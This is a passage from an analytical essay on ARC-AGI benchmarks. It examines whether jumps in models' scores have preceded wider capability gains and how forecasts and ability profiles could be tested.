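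### Astra's notes and programs

Four months after the GPT-5.5 replays, GPT-6 Astra left very different records. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. The note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" listed three changes, in order, to two coloured mechanisms. Another note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models write such notes, but less precisely.

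In the PRO-LONG trial, Astra also wrote programs to solve the games. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find a route, then added the combat rules and patrol movements. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the board.

The notes suggest that Astra had worked out how these games operate, but a model's notes may leave out much of what determines its moves. ARC Prize chose the examples because they were interesting. It also sees less of Astra's reasoning when the model runs in the Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9% score, because OpenAI's system hides that reasoning.

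Programs are stronger evidence than notes because anyone can run them and compare their predictions with the game. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a program that simulates the game. One version has the program repaired whenever it fails to reproduce the game so far, which made the simulations much more accurate. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Tycho completed all 183 levels of the public games.

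*Schema* describes a similar system, with which Claude Fable 5 and Sol each completed all 25 public games, up from 14 and 15 with ordinary coding tools. The paper concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments. Its results support this for the public games when human-designed software makes the models check their theories. They don't show that the models would do so unprompted, and a program that reproduces every move so far could still be wrong about a situation that hasn't come up yet.

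A dataset published in October could let researchers count the game mechanisms players understand instead of relying on selected examples. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) lists 320 mechanisms that a player needs to finish the public games, and uses code to detect when a player triggers one. It matches these moments with recordings of people thinking aloud and with the records of AI agents. Researchers could use it to compare how soon people and models grasp the same mechanism. But the dataset relies on GPT-5.6 Sol to infer people's beliefs from the recordings, and people's accounts of their own thinking can also be unreliable.

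### Whether the method matters

Arguably, a model's method doesn't matter if it keeps solving new tasks, just as a chess program doesn't have to think like a grandmaster to win. A few examples always allow several rules, and the intended one is the one people find natural. Very high scores also leave little room for shortcuts that often fail. If a model used unintended rules on a third of the tasks, and each kind of rule succeeded as often as it did for o3, the model would score only about 82%. This estimate is rough because the success rates come from one older model on easier puzzles, but it suggests that a model scoring 95% rarely uses rules that unreliable.

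The other view is that the method matters because some shortcuts work throughout a test and fail outside it. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver had to identify the shape at the bottom of a pile. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which usually works because other shapes cover part of the bottom one. Beger and colleagues note that this rule gives the right answer on every test grid for that puzzle. It would fail if the bottom shape were almost fully visible. Hidden tasks may not expose such a shortcut if the same designers made them in the same way. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these tests, raises the related worry that leading models' gains may come mostly from training on huge numbers of artificial puzzles.

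The first reading is enough to predict how a model will do on more tasks of the same kind, since its results on hidden tasks already measure that. It isn't enough to predict how the model will do on unfamiliar software or scientific work, where the regularities of a puzzle set no longer hold. That prediction is safer if the model found the intended rules. The evidence that models find them is stronger for the games than for the puzzles. Models have written working simulations of the games, but nobody has published a study of the rules stated by the models that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

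## Whether past jumps in score came before wider gains

Even if a model finds the intended rules, its score doesn't help a forecaster if the wider gains came first. Mike Knoop, co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, thinks scores usually rise before the wider gains. He argued this in an interview on the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, which TBPN's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) summarises. ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for five years, until reasoning models arrived. ARC-AGI-2 was solved about a year later, when the models of November and December 2025 became good at agentic coding, which means writing, running and repairing software over many steps with little supervision. Knoop concluded that the tests identify gaps in ability before closing them becomes economically useful. He expected ARC-AGI-3 to signal when AI agents could work in open-ended fields that were new to them.

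The table compares each jump in score with the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, and results in mathematics and programming. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. The ECI figures come from Epoch AI, and the time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its later updates.

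| Jump | ECI | Time horizon | Mathematics and programming | When the ARC-AGI gain came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, Dec 2024: 5% to 75.7% | faster growth since April 2024 | faster growth since 2024 | competition maths jumps in Sep 2024; olympiad gold in Jul 2025 | after the first gains, before later ones |
| ARC-AGI-2, late 2025 to Feb 2026: 37.6% to 84.6% | steady growth | 5 hours to about 12 hours | olympiad gold in Jul 2025; coding agents in Nov–Dec 2025 | after the maths, alongside the coding |
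| ARC-AGI-3, Jul to Sep 2026: 7.8% to 62.7% or more | steady growth | beyond METR's reliable range | open maths problems by Jul 2026; FrontierMath Tier 4 in Sep | after some gains, alongside others |

### December 2024

Reasoning models reached the public three months before ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. ARC-AGI-1 scores showed little of this improvement that autumn. The preview version of o1 got about 21% on the public tasks, roughly the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't trained as a reasoning model.

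The jump in December coincided with one in mathematics. When OpenAI announced o3, it also reported that the model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%.

Later events are better evidence for Knoop. On the day of the announcement, Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later that year, as ARC Prize notes, an AI system solved every problem at the ICPC, the main programming contest for university teams. Anyone who followed Chollet's advice had about seven months' notice of the gold medal, but the o1 results would have given ten. Chollet also named no ability or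 date, so no later result could have proved him wrong.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, eight months before o3. This is only weak evidence against ARC-AGI-1 as an early signal, because Epoch found the turning point in hindsight, with data up to December 2025. When o3's ARC-AGI-1 score was released, it was one of the clearer public signs that progress had sped up.

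### Late 2025 to early 2026

ARC Prize's explanation of ARC-AGI-2 changed after the scores rose. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize linked the test to "refinement loops", in which a program proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. It did not mention coding agents in the review. By March 2026, Knoop was calling them the breakthrough that the test had marked. The two ideas are related, since a coding agent also runs its work and fixes what fails, and ARC Prize may have understood the result better by then. But it made the link to coding agents only after their breakthrough, so the link does not count as a forecast.

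The puzzle scores didn't rise much earlier than coding ability either, and the two seem to have improved together. When the new coding models appeared in November and December 2025, the best results on ARC-AGI-2 were 37.6% and 54.2%. The record reached 84.6% in February, with an upgraded version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and passed 90% in July. METR's time horizon rose over much the same period, from 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. That increase is approximate because METR revised its method in March, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

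In mathematics, a major gain came before much progress on ARC-AGI-2. TBPN's *Mike Knoop* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Knoop took slow progress on the test as a sign that current language models had exhausted existing knowledge and that AGI needed new research ideas. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad a month later. Nobody could have predicted that result from ARC-AGI-2, on which the best commercial models had scored about 3% that spring.

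Chollet has given a reason to doubt that the jump in ARC-AGI-2 scores marked a breakthrough. According to a reply to a comment by intenex on the forum Hacker News, he warned in February 2026 that ARC-AGI-3 scores would rise fast if the big laboratories started "directly targeting the benchmark like they did for ARC-2". If companies did target ARC-AGI-2, the timing of the jump partly reflects when they decided to work on that benchmark.

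The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* credits the saturation of both puzzle sets largely to software built around the models, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. If that is right, coding agents helped produce the scores, so the scores can't have predicted the agents. This explanation fits some of the most expensive entries, but not the verified results of commercial models, because ARC Prize gives those models no tools on the puzzles.

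### July to September 2026

The latest jump was the fastest, but the ECI rose at about its usual pace during it. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% on 24 July to 62.7% or 99.9% in early September, depending on the harness. In those six weeks, the best ECI score rose from 165 to 167. The index normally gains 14 or 15 points a year, or a little over one and a half points in six weeks.

When Epoch AI launched its index, the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task time horizon. At that rate, a two-point gain would lengthen the horizon by about a third. This can't be confirmed with METR's current tasks, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring.

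Yet GPT-6 Astra's results in some fields were very strong. It scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports that Astra then solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on an earlier version of the problems.

Epoch's Erdős benchmark contains 68 questions raised by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had settled. FrontierMath problems, by contrast, have known answers. With a fixed budget per problem, Astra solved two of the Erdős problems, and no other model solved any. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Across all its attempts, it solved five different problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each.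 Another 172 attempts, on most of the remaining problems, produced no solutions. MindStudio, which sells AI software, describes the gain on these problems as small. Two out of 68 is a low score, but each solution is new mathematics, so solving any is a real change from solving none.

Scores on computer security tests also rose sharply. Willison lists 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, and 99.2% and 68.7% on a test of working out what compiled programs do. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, the highest level on its scale of cybersecurity risk, and it confirmed that rating on 1 September. Some of Astra's ExploitBench result probably reflects knowledge of old flaws, since noze reports that its score fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

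Part of the mismatch with the ECI comes from how Epoch builds it. Many cybersecurity benchmarks count only towards Epoch's separate Cyber ECI, so a model can become much better at attacking software without its general ECI score rising much. Epoch also can't learn much from a nearly perfect FrontierMath score about how far a model's ability exceeds the test's difficulty. Astra was also weaker elsewhere. In OpenAI's own launch tables, noze points out, it came fourth on Artificial Analysis's index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

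One argument that the ARC-AGI-3 jump signalled wider progress is that the largest gains in mathematics and security arrived in the same model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model a "meaningful step change", both in solving unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. The general index averages such gains with weaker results on older kinds of test, so it may understate how much large gains in a few important fields matter.

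People who trust broad averages can reply that the ECI moved as they would have predicted. Someone forecasting from ARC-AGI-3 alone would have expected a much larger general gain than someone extending the ECI trend, and would have been less accurate. The sharp gains also appeared in only some fields, a pattern that separate investments in mathematics, security and games would produce too.

Sceptics also argue that the official score rose late because the official test had been holding it down. In July, when Sol scored 7.78%, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* listed several commercial games Sol could already play, including a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*. That game came out after Sol's training data ended, though as the sequel to a well-known game it was less unfamiliar than the ARC-AGI-3 games. Intenex quotes an OpenAI estimate that Sol would have scored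 roughly 30% with its memory intact. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wondered how a model that could play around with Erdős problems could beat fewer than one in ten games that an ordinary person finds reasonably easy.

Models were already strong in mathematics and programming while their scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games were in single figures, so the jump in scores came after the gains in those fields. In security, the jump and the gain came at about the same time. The jump could still precede a later gain, such as the ability Knoop named in March to work in open-ended fields that are new to the agent.

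### October and November 2026

Most of the striking news since September has been about mathematics. Zvi reports in his weekly newsletter, *AI #190*, that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems in early October. The solutions came from an unreleased model for which ARC Prize has published no score, so they can't show that a high ARC-AGI-3 score precedes mathematical discovery. He also reports that a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 bounty.

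On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of Claude (NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026)). Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3 eleven days earlier. Even if other mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be weak evidence that ARC-AGI scores rise before wider gains, because AI systems had been improving quickly in mathematics for two years, often while their ARC-AGI scores were low.

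Elon Musk said the announcement showed that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still can't drive a car everywhere without supervision, which most 17-year-olds can learn to do in 20 hours. Another user answered that the 17-year-old had trained for 17 years. LeCun's objection, like Chollet's definition of intelligence, concerns how much experience a system needs to learn something. Astra learned small games in fewer moves than people, but nothing announced in October or November shows the same efficiency outside games.

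Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3 in October. Zvi wrote that month that it was too early to know whether Argon lived up to its benchmarks. Two or three months is a short time to look for wider gains, given that the olympiad gold came seven months after o3.

### Forecasts made from the scores

People have drawn forecasts from flat scores as well as from jumps. Several of the best known concern when models would solve the test itself:

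| Date | Forecast or inference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Chollet doubts that language models will saturate ARC-AGI-1 within a year | o3 scores up to 87.5% after six months |
| June 2025 | Knoop infers from slow progress on ARC-AGI-2 that AGI needs new ideas | best score on the test passes 90% after 13 months |
| February 2026 | Chollet expects ARC-AGI-3 to be saturated in about a year | Astra scores 99.9% in September |
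| July 2026 | Alberto extends the trend and gets saturation by the end of the year | Astra scores 99.9% in September |

The forum essay *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast* discusses an interview in which Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, asked Chollet the 2024 question. Chollet could fairly say that o3 was not the kind of language model they had talked about, since he credited it with an ability to adapt that earlier GPT models had never shown. But o3 would have badly surprised a forecaster who relied on his doubts.

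Chollet's forecast for ARC-AGI-3 was more careful. Another reply to intenex quotes him as saying, after Astra's release, that he had answered "in about a year, though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". He added that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected. His forecast is hard to grade because nobody outside the companies knows how much they targeted the games. Alberto did better using only a line on a chart, although the best score under the Standard harness in September was still only 62.7%. He did not take his trend as a reason to expect AGI, which he thought was still quite far away.

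Others used ARC-AGI-2 to make much larger claims. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* covers Chollet's 2025 argument that scores of 0–2% were evidence against reaching general intelligence through larger models alone. That spring, sceptics on the Effective Altruism Forum cited the same flat scores among their reasons for expecting no AGI before 2030. It is too early to test that forecast, but the scores no longer support it. One of these sceptics also correctly suspected that some famous deadline for AGI would pass before a model solved ARC-AGI-2. Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed, and the best score on the test at that point was 54%.

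A flat score on ARC-AGI doesn't necessarily mean slow progress. On the curve that Epoch fits to the benchmark, a model that improves from 120 to 130 on the ECI should gain only about three percentage points, while one that improves from 140 to 150 should gain about 47. At the recent pace, each ten-point improvement takes about eight months. The score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even if the underlying ability grows at a constant rate. One commenter made roughly this point to the sceptics in 2025, saying that models might suddenly become able to solve the puzzles within a generation or two, as had happened with other benchmarks.

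If steady growth can produce a jump in score, as it does on the same curve, then the jump is no reason to expect growth to speed up.

### Chollet's dates for AGI

At the time of the 2024 interview, some people treated ARC-AGI-1 as close to a test for AGI. TwinMind's *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*, a summary of a clip from the interview, includes the suggestion that a model scoring 80% could mean AGI within a year. The summary leaves unclear whether Patel or Chollet said this, but the clip's title attributes the general idea to Chollet. The summary also records a preference for a model that had not trained on material anticipating the test. o3 passed 80% that December, after training on the public tasks, but Chollet did not call it AGI, so the threshold turned out to need more conditions.

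QOSHE's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) says Chollet has a reputation as "a bit of an AI bear". But in another conversation with Patel, in August 2025, he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, or roughly 2030. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the newest version, were still low, so he can't have been reacting to a jump there. He was more likely reacting to the arrival of reasoning models, which he had described in January as the first to show any fluid intelligence.

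Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has also brought forward his estimate for human-level AI. He said five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The article attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with agents. If someone who follows different evidence moves in the same direction, Chollet's revision is weak evidence that he learned anything extra from ARC-AGI. The Next Web reports that Knoop said after Astra's result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

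### Three jumps and a choice of breakthroughs

The record is too short to show that ARC-AGI has predictive power, even if every jump had been followed by a breakthrough. Suppose, for illustration, that someone looking back could find an impressive breakthrough in 80% of six-month periods in recent AI history. Three jumps would then all have a breakthrough nearby about half the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). If the figure were 20%, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and three out of three would be impressive. AI has produced so much news since 2024 that 80% is closer to the truth.

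Choosing the breakthrough afterwards makes a match even more likely. ARC-AGI-2 could have been credited with predicting refinement loops, coding agents or the olympiad gold, depending on which fitted best.

The foundation picks tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new version start near the bottom, and they will eventually rise steeply if models keep improving in any way that helps with the tasks. Since a jump on each version is expected, forecasters can learn only from its timing. They might also learn something from the choice of tasks. If the foundation is good at spotting the weakness that most limits models, fixing that weakness should help elsewhere too. This is the best argument for expecting future versions to be useful, but it relies on the designers' judgement, which forecasters could consult without waiting for scores.

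### Registering a forecast in advance

Knoop's claim about ARC-AGI-3 was better than the earlier ones in one respect. In March 2026, when every leading model scored under 1%, he named the ability that progress on the benchmark should signal. He gave no measure of that ability and no deadline, so it is still impossible to tell whether he was right.

Knoop says that work on ARC-AGI-4 has begun, which gives the foundation a chance to write down a complete forecast before any model takes the test. It might look like this, with invented thresholds:

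1. The forecast starts when a general-purpose model first passes 50% on the hidden ARC-AGI-4 tasks under the Standard harness.
2. The outcome is a gain of at least ten points in the best ECI score over the following six months, with every version of ARC-AGI left out of the index. The recent trend would give about seven.
3. The foundation states a probability for that outcome, say 60%.
4. Another forecaster, who sees the ECI's history but no ARC-AGI scores, also states one, say 40%.

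The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). A lower score is better. If the gain occurs, the foundation scores 0.16 and its rival 0.36. If it doesn't, the scores are reversed. One result proves little, so the foundation would have to make many such forecasts, including some for periods without a jump.

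ARC Prize needn't wait years for more evidence. Between July and November 2026, it published ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 entries. For each new model, it could use the ARC-AGI-3 score to predict results on tests nobody had yet run, then compare its errors with those of a forecaster who knew only the model's release date and its scores on other benchmarks. Because the models resemble each other, 19 forecasts would provide less evidence than 19 independent ones, but more than three jumps explained in hindsight.

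AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs prominent predictions about AI and grades them against dated evidence. By 4 September it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only the forecast of an olympiad gold medal had come true. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters. None of the five settled forecasts was based on an ARC-AGI score.

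## What a profile of abilities would have to show

Forecasts based on ARC-AGI are hard to grade partly because researchers have no agreed measure of the general capability that the scores are supposed to forecast. The indices described earlier reduce each model to a single number. Some researchers would replace that number with a profile, a set of separate scores for abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception. A profile could show whether a gain on abstract puzzles came with gains in other abilities. But it can mislead in all the ways a single score can, so its designers would have to show that it doesn't.

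### Five conditions

Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. He points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular set of problems. A measure of generality has to justify a much broader inference, from performance on a set of tasks to ability at nearly everything a mind might do. The table lists five conditions such a measure should meet, each with a result that would show it had failed.

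| Condition | What it requires | A result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The tasks are new to the system | Scores drop on equally difficult tasks written after the model's training ended |
| Breadth | A stated theory decides which abilities count | A second team picks tasks by the same theory and gets a very different ranking of models |
| Comparability | Equal scores mean equal ability, whatever the system or harness | Two models score the same under one harness and far apart under another |
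| Reliability | A model that can do a task does it every time, with small changes too | The model fails when testers repeat or reword tasks it has solved |
| Added prediction | The score improves forecasts of outside performance | Forecasts from release date and existing indices are just as accurate without it |

Comparability extends what psychologists call measurement invariance to the software around the model. It can conflict with novelty. Writing new tasks every year keeps them unfamiliar to the models, but a higher score may then mean only that this year's tasks were easier. Testers can make scores comparable across years by reusing some secret tasks in every edition, at the risk that those tasks leak.

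Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

### What a new test adds to a forecast

Added prediction is the condition that matters most to a forecaster, and a high correlation is not enough to meet it. Suppose that someone already forecasts how well new models will do at bookkeeping, using their release dates and ECI scores. These forecasts correlate at 0.85 with the results, so they explain 72% of the variation. Two new tests then become available. The share that the old forecast and a new test explain together is:

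> share explained = (a² + b² − 2abc) ÷ (1 − c²)

Here *a* is the old forecast's correlation with the bookkeeping results, *b* is the new test's correlation with them, and *c* is the correlation between the old forecast and the new test. All the numbers are invented:

| New test | Correlation with bookkeeping (b) | Correlation with old forecast (c) | Share explained together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
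| Test A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 72.9% | 0.6 points |
| Test B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 82.3% | 10.1 points |

When combined with what the forecaster already knew, Test B improves the prediction far more than Test A does, even though Test A alone correlates more strongly with bookkeeping. Test A adds almost nothing because it mostly duplicates information the forecaster already had.

The forecaster also has to check the gain on models that were not used to fit the formula. With only ten models, a column of random numbers would appear to add about three and a half points on average, more than test A really does. Zhu's prediction of economic benchmarks from other benchmarks, described earlier, passed a check of this kind, though he did not try it on later models.

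### Ten abilities and one percentage

The best-known attempt at a profile takes its list of abilities from human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities at least match those of a well-educated adult in range and level. The paper's co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, the critic who objected to Jensen Huang's announcement.

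They chose the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's division between fluid and crystallised ability and now underlies most professional IQ tests. It places a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the choice to a list of 16 broad abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. Each of the ten they use is worth ten points:

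| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Graders divide each ability's ten points among narrower skills. For on-the-spot reasoning, they assign four points to induction, two each to deduction and to understanding what other people believe, and one each to planning and to adapting when an unstated rule changes. GPT-5 lost two of the four induction points and the adaptation point.

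ARC-AGI belongs under on-the-spot reasoning, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, so success on it can add only a small part of the total. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. Perfecting every kind of on-the-spot reasoning, with no other improvement, would have raised its total from 57% to 60%. By this definition, the climb from near zero to near the maximum on all three versions of ARC-AGI is compatible with very little progress towards AGI, or with a lot if the models also improved at the other nine abilities during the same years.

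The profile adds most on long-term memory storage. A person who hears a colleague's name on Monday can usually recall it on Tuesday. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because they kept nothing of this kind between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers hide this weakness by giving models very long context windows, and they count the use of context as working memory. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result under the Provider Adapter harness shows that the model can use its reasoning from earlier in a game, but is not evidence that it would remember the game next week.

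The total score is less exact than it looks, because two careful graders could reach different totals for the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues published task descriptions with examples, but left graders to choose the best available tests and judge the results by hand. This makes the score harder to train for. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

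### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are a choice, which they defend because it rewards breadth. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but puts half of the weight on sensorimotor ability, so a system with no body could score at most 50%, however well it reasoned. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out more generally that the theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves the weights, the conditions for memory and the method of combining scores to whoever applies it.

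The method of combining ability scores may matter more than the weights. An ordinary average lets strong abilities offset weak ones, so a system could score 90% without being able to remember anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves and recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes averages that penalize weak abilities. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, is 30%, and the harmonic mean is 18%. Fourati calculates averages across the whole range from the ordinary to the harmonic and takes the area under the resulting curve. This measure lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (he uses a slightly different version of its scores) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

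These lower figures depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces every zero with a tiny number. His results match a replacement of one millionth of the maximum score. If he had used 1% of the maximum, GPT-5's overall figure would have been about 36% instead of 24%. The objection to simple averaging is sound, but the 24% should not be taken as a measurement, because no experiment distinguishes a memory score of one millionth of the maximum from a score of one hundredth.

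Fourati also argues that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 than 58% is. The resemblance was probably a coincidence. If ARC-AGI-2 scores tracked balanced ability, GPT-6.2, with 95.8%, would be close to complete on all ten abilities, but a puzzle score can't show that a model's hearing or long-term memory is close to complete.

### Rating what each task demands

A profile can also start from the tasks. The ADeLe Team, whose method appeared in *Nature* in 2026, defined 18 scales in advance, including several for reasoning and for knowledge of different sciences. Experts wrote a guide to the levels of each scale, so any question can be rated for how much of each ability it requires. Testers then run a model on many rated questions and plot how often it succeeds at each level.

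Suppose a chemistry question requires level 4 scientific knowledge and level 2 reasoning. A model that usually succeeds up to level 3 in scientific knowledge and level 5 in reasoning will probably get it wrong. Its profile, unlike a total score, would show that missing knowledge is the likely reason.

The team's argument for fixing the abilities beforehand applies directly to the general factor. Factor analysis finds abilities from the differences between models, so it cannot detect an ability that every model in the sample has or that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on long-term memory storage. An index can therefore have a very strong general factor and still miss an ability that every person has. The team adds that scales such as the ECI shift as new models and benchmarks enter the data, whereas a question rated level 4 stays at level 4.

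ADeLe's predictions are good but not precise. The team measured them by AUROC, the chance that the method rates a question the model answered correctly as more likely to succeed than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across 15 models, the average was 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for tasks left out of the fitting. The small drop suggests that the demand ratings capture something that carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

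The "unseen" tasks are ones the team hadn't used to fit its predictor. The models may have seen them in training, because the questions come from existing benchmarks. AUROC measures how well the predictor separates the questions a given model gets right from those it gets wrong. Much of the success could come from recognising hard questions, which a simple difficulty rating might do almost as well. A forecaster can't use AUROC to judge whether next year's model will be better at bookkeeping than its release date suggests. The newest OpenAI model among the 15 is o1, so the results leave out o3 and the later models that did well on ARC-AGI-1.

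The ratings also help check what benchmarks measure. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with the abilities the questions demanded. The best match was 40%, for a set of science problems. The match was zero for nine of the 14, including question sets from the SAT and the law-school admission test. These figures depend on the team's own scales and on how it matched the designers' claims to those scales. Even so, a test can clearly draw on much more than its name suggests. Rating the ARC-AGI-3 games this way would help show how much of a score depends on memory or attention rather than on working out rules.

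Google DeepMind proposed its own cognitive framework in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The ADeLe Team considers it similar to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but better grounded, with a different list of abilities. The team objects that neither has general scales for rating tasks, which it thinks limits how well they can predict performance. The team has a rival method to promote, but the objection is reasonable, because a list of abilities helps organise results but forecasters also need a rule for using those abilities to predict performance on a new task. The team also found that the initial choice of list matters fairly little if researchers then test which parts of it predict success.

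### Whether the parts of a profile are separate

A profile of abilities is more useful than a single number only if its scores can vary independently, so that no one score predicts all the others.

People are often creative in one field and ordinary in another. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) grouped 67 text-based tests of creativity into six areas, such as humour, storytelling and scientific ideas. Across 83 language models, one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in scores, so a profile of a model's creativity in the six areas would add little to a single overall score. On five tasks that people also took, creativity was more general in models than in people.

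The grouping probably raises that percentage, because averaging many tests within each area removes the peculiarities of individual tests before the analysis. The models also varied widely in size, which Kearns has shown can produce a large shared factor. Beaty and colleagues did find that creativity was separable from general knowledge and reasoning, though related to both. Telling a model to be creative also improved its results far more than switching on its reasoning. So creativity may deserve one place in a broader profile rather than six.

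Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, looked for separate abilities with three tests that psychologists use on people. They call the collection NeuroCognition:

- Matrix problems in the style of Raven's, as pictures or as strings of symbols.
- A search for tokens hidden in boxes, which tests whether the player keeps track of the boxes already opened. Models receive a record of their past moves, so they have to use the information but needn't remember it.
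- The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player matches cards by an unstated rule, such as colour. After five correct answers in a row the rule changes without warning. A player who needs ten guesses to get those five scores 0.5 for that rule.

The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues treat this as evidence that their test predicts general capability. The high correlation is also a reason to doubt that the combined score adds much, since the score resembles test A in the bookkeeping example. They did not adjust for release date, and with only ten models the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.97.

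The separate tests are more informative. Scores on the picture matrices correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 but at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. The correlation with ARC-AGI-2 is based on six models, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. If the gap between the two correlations is real, ARC-AGI-2 shares something with visual matrix problems that most benchmarks miss. That would support the ARC Prize Foundation's claim to measure something distinctive, but it would weaken the case that gains on ARC-AGI-2 accompany wider progress.

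Another problem is that the picture matrices come from RAVEN, the set in which Hu and colleagues found a shortcut through the answer choices. A language model that had never trained on the set might not discover the shortcut, but a high score can't rule out that it did.

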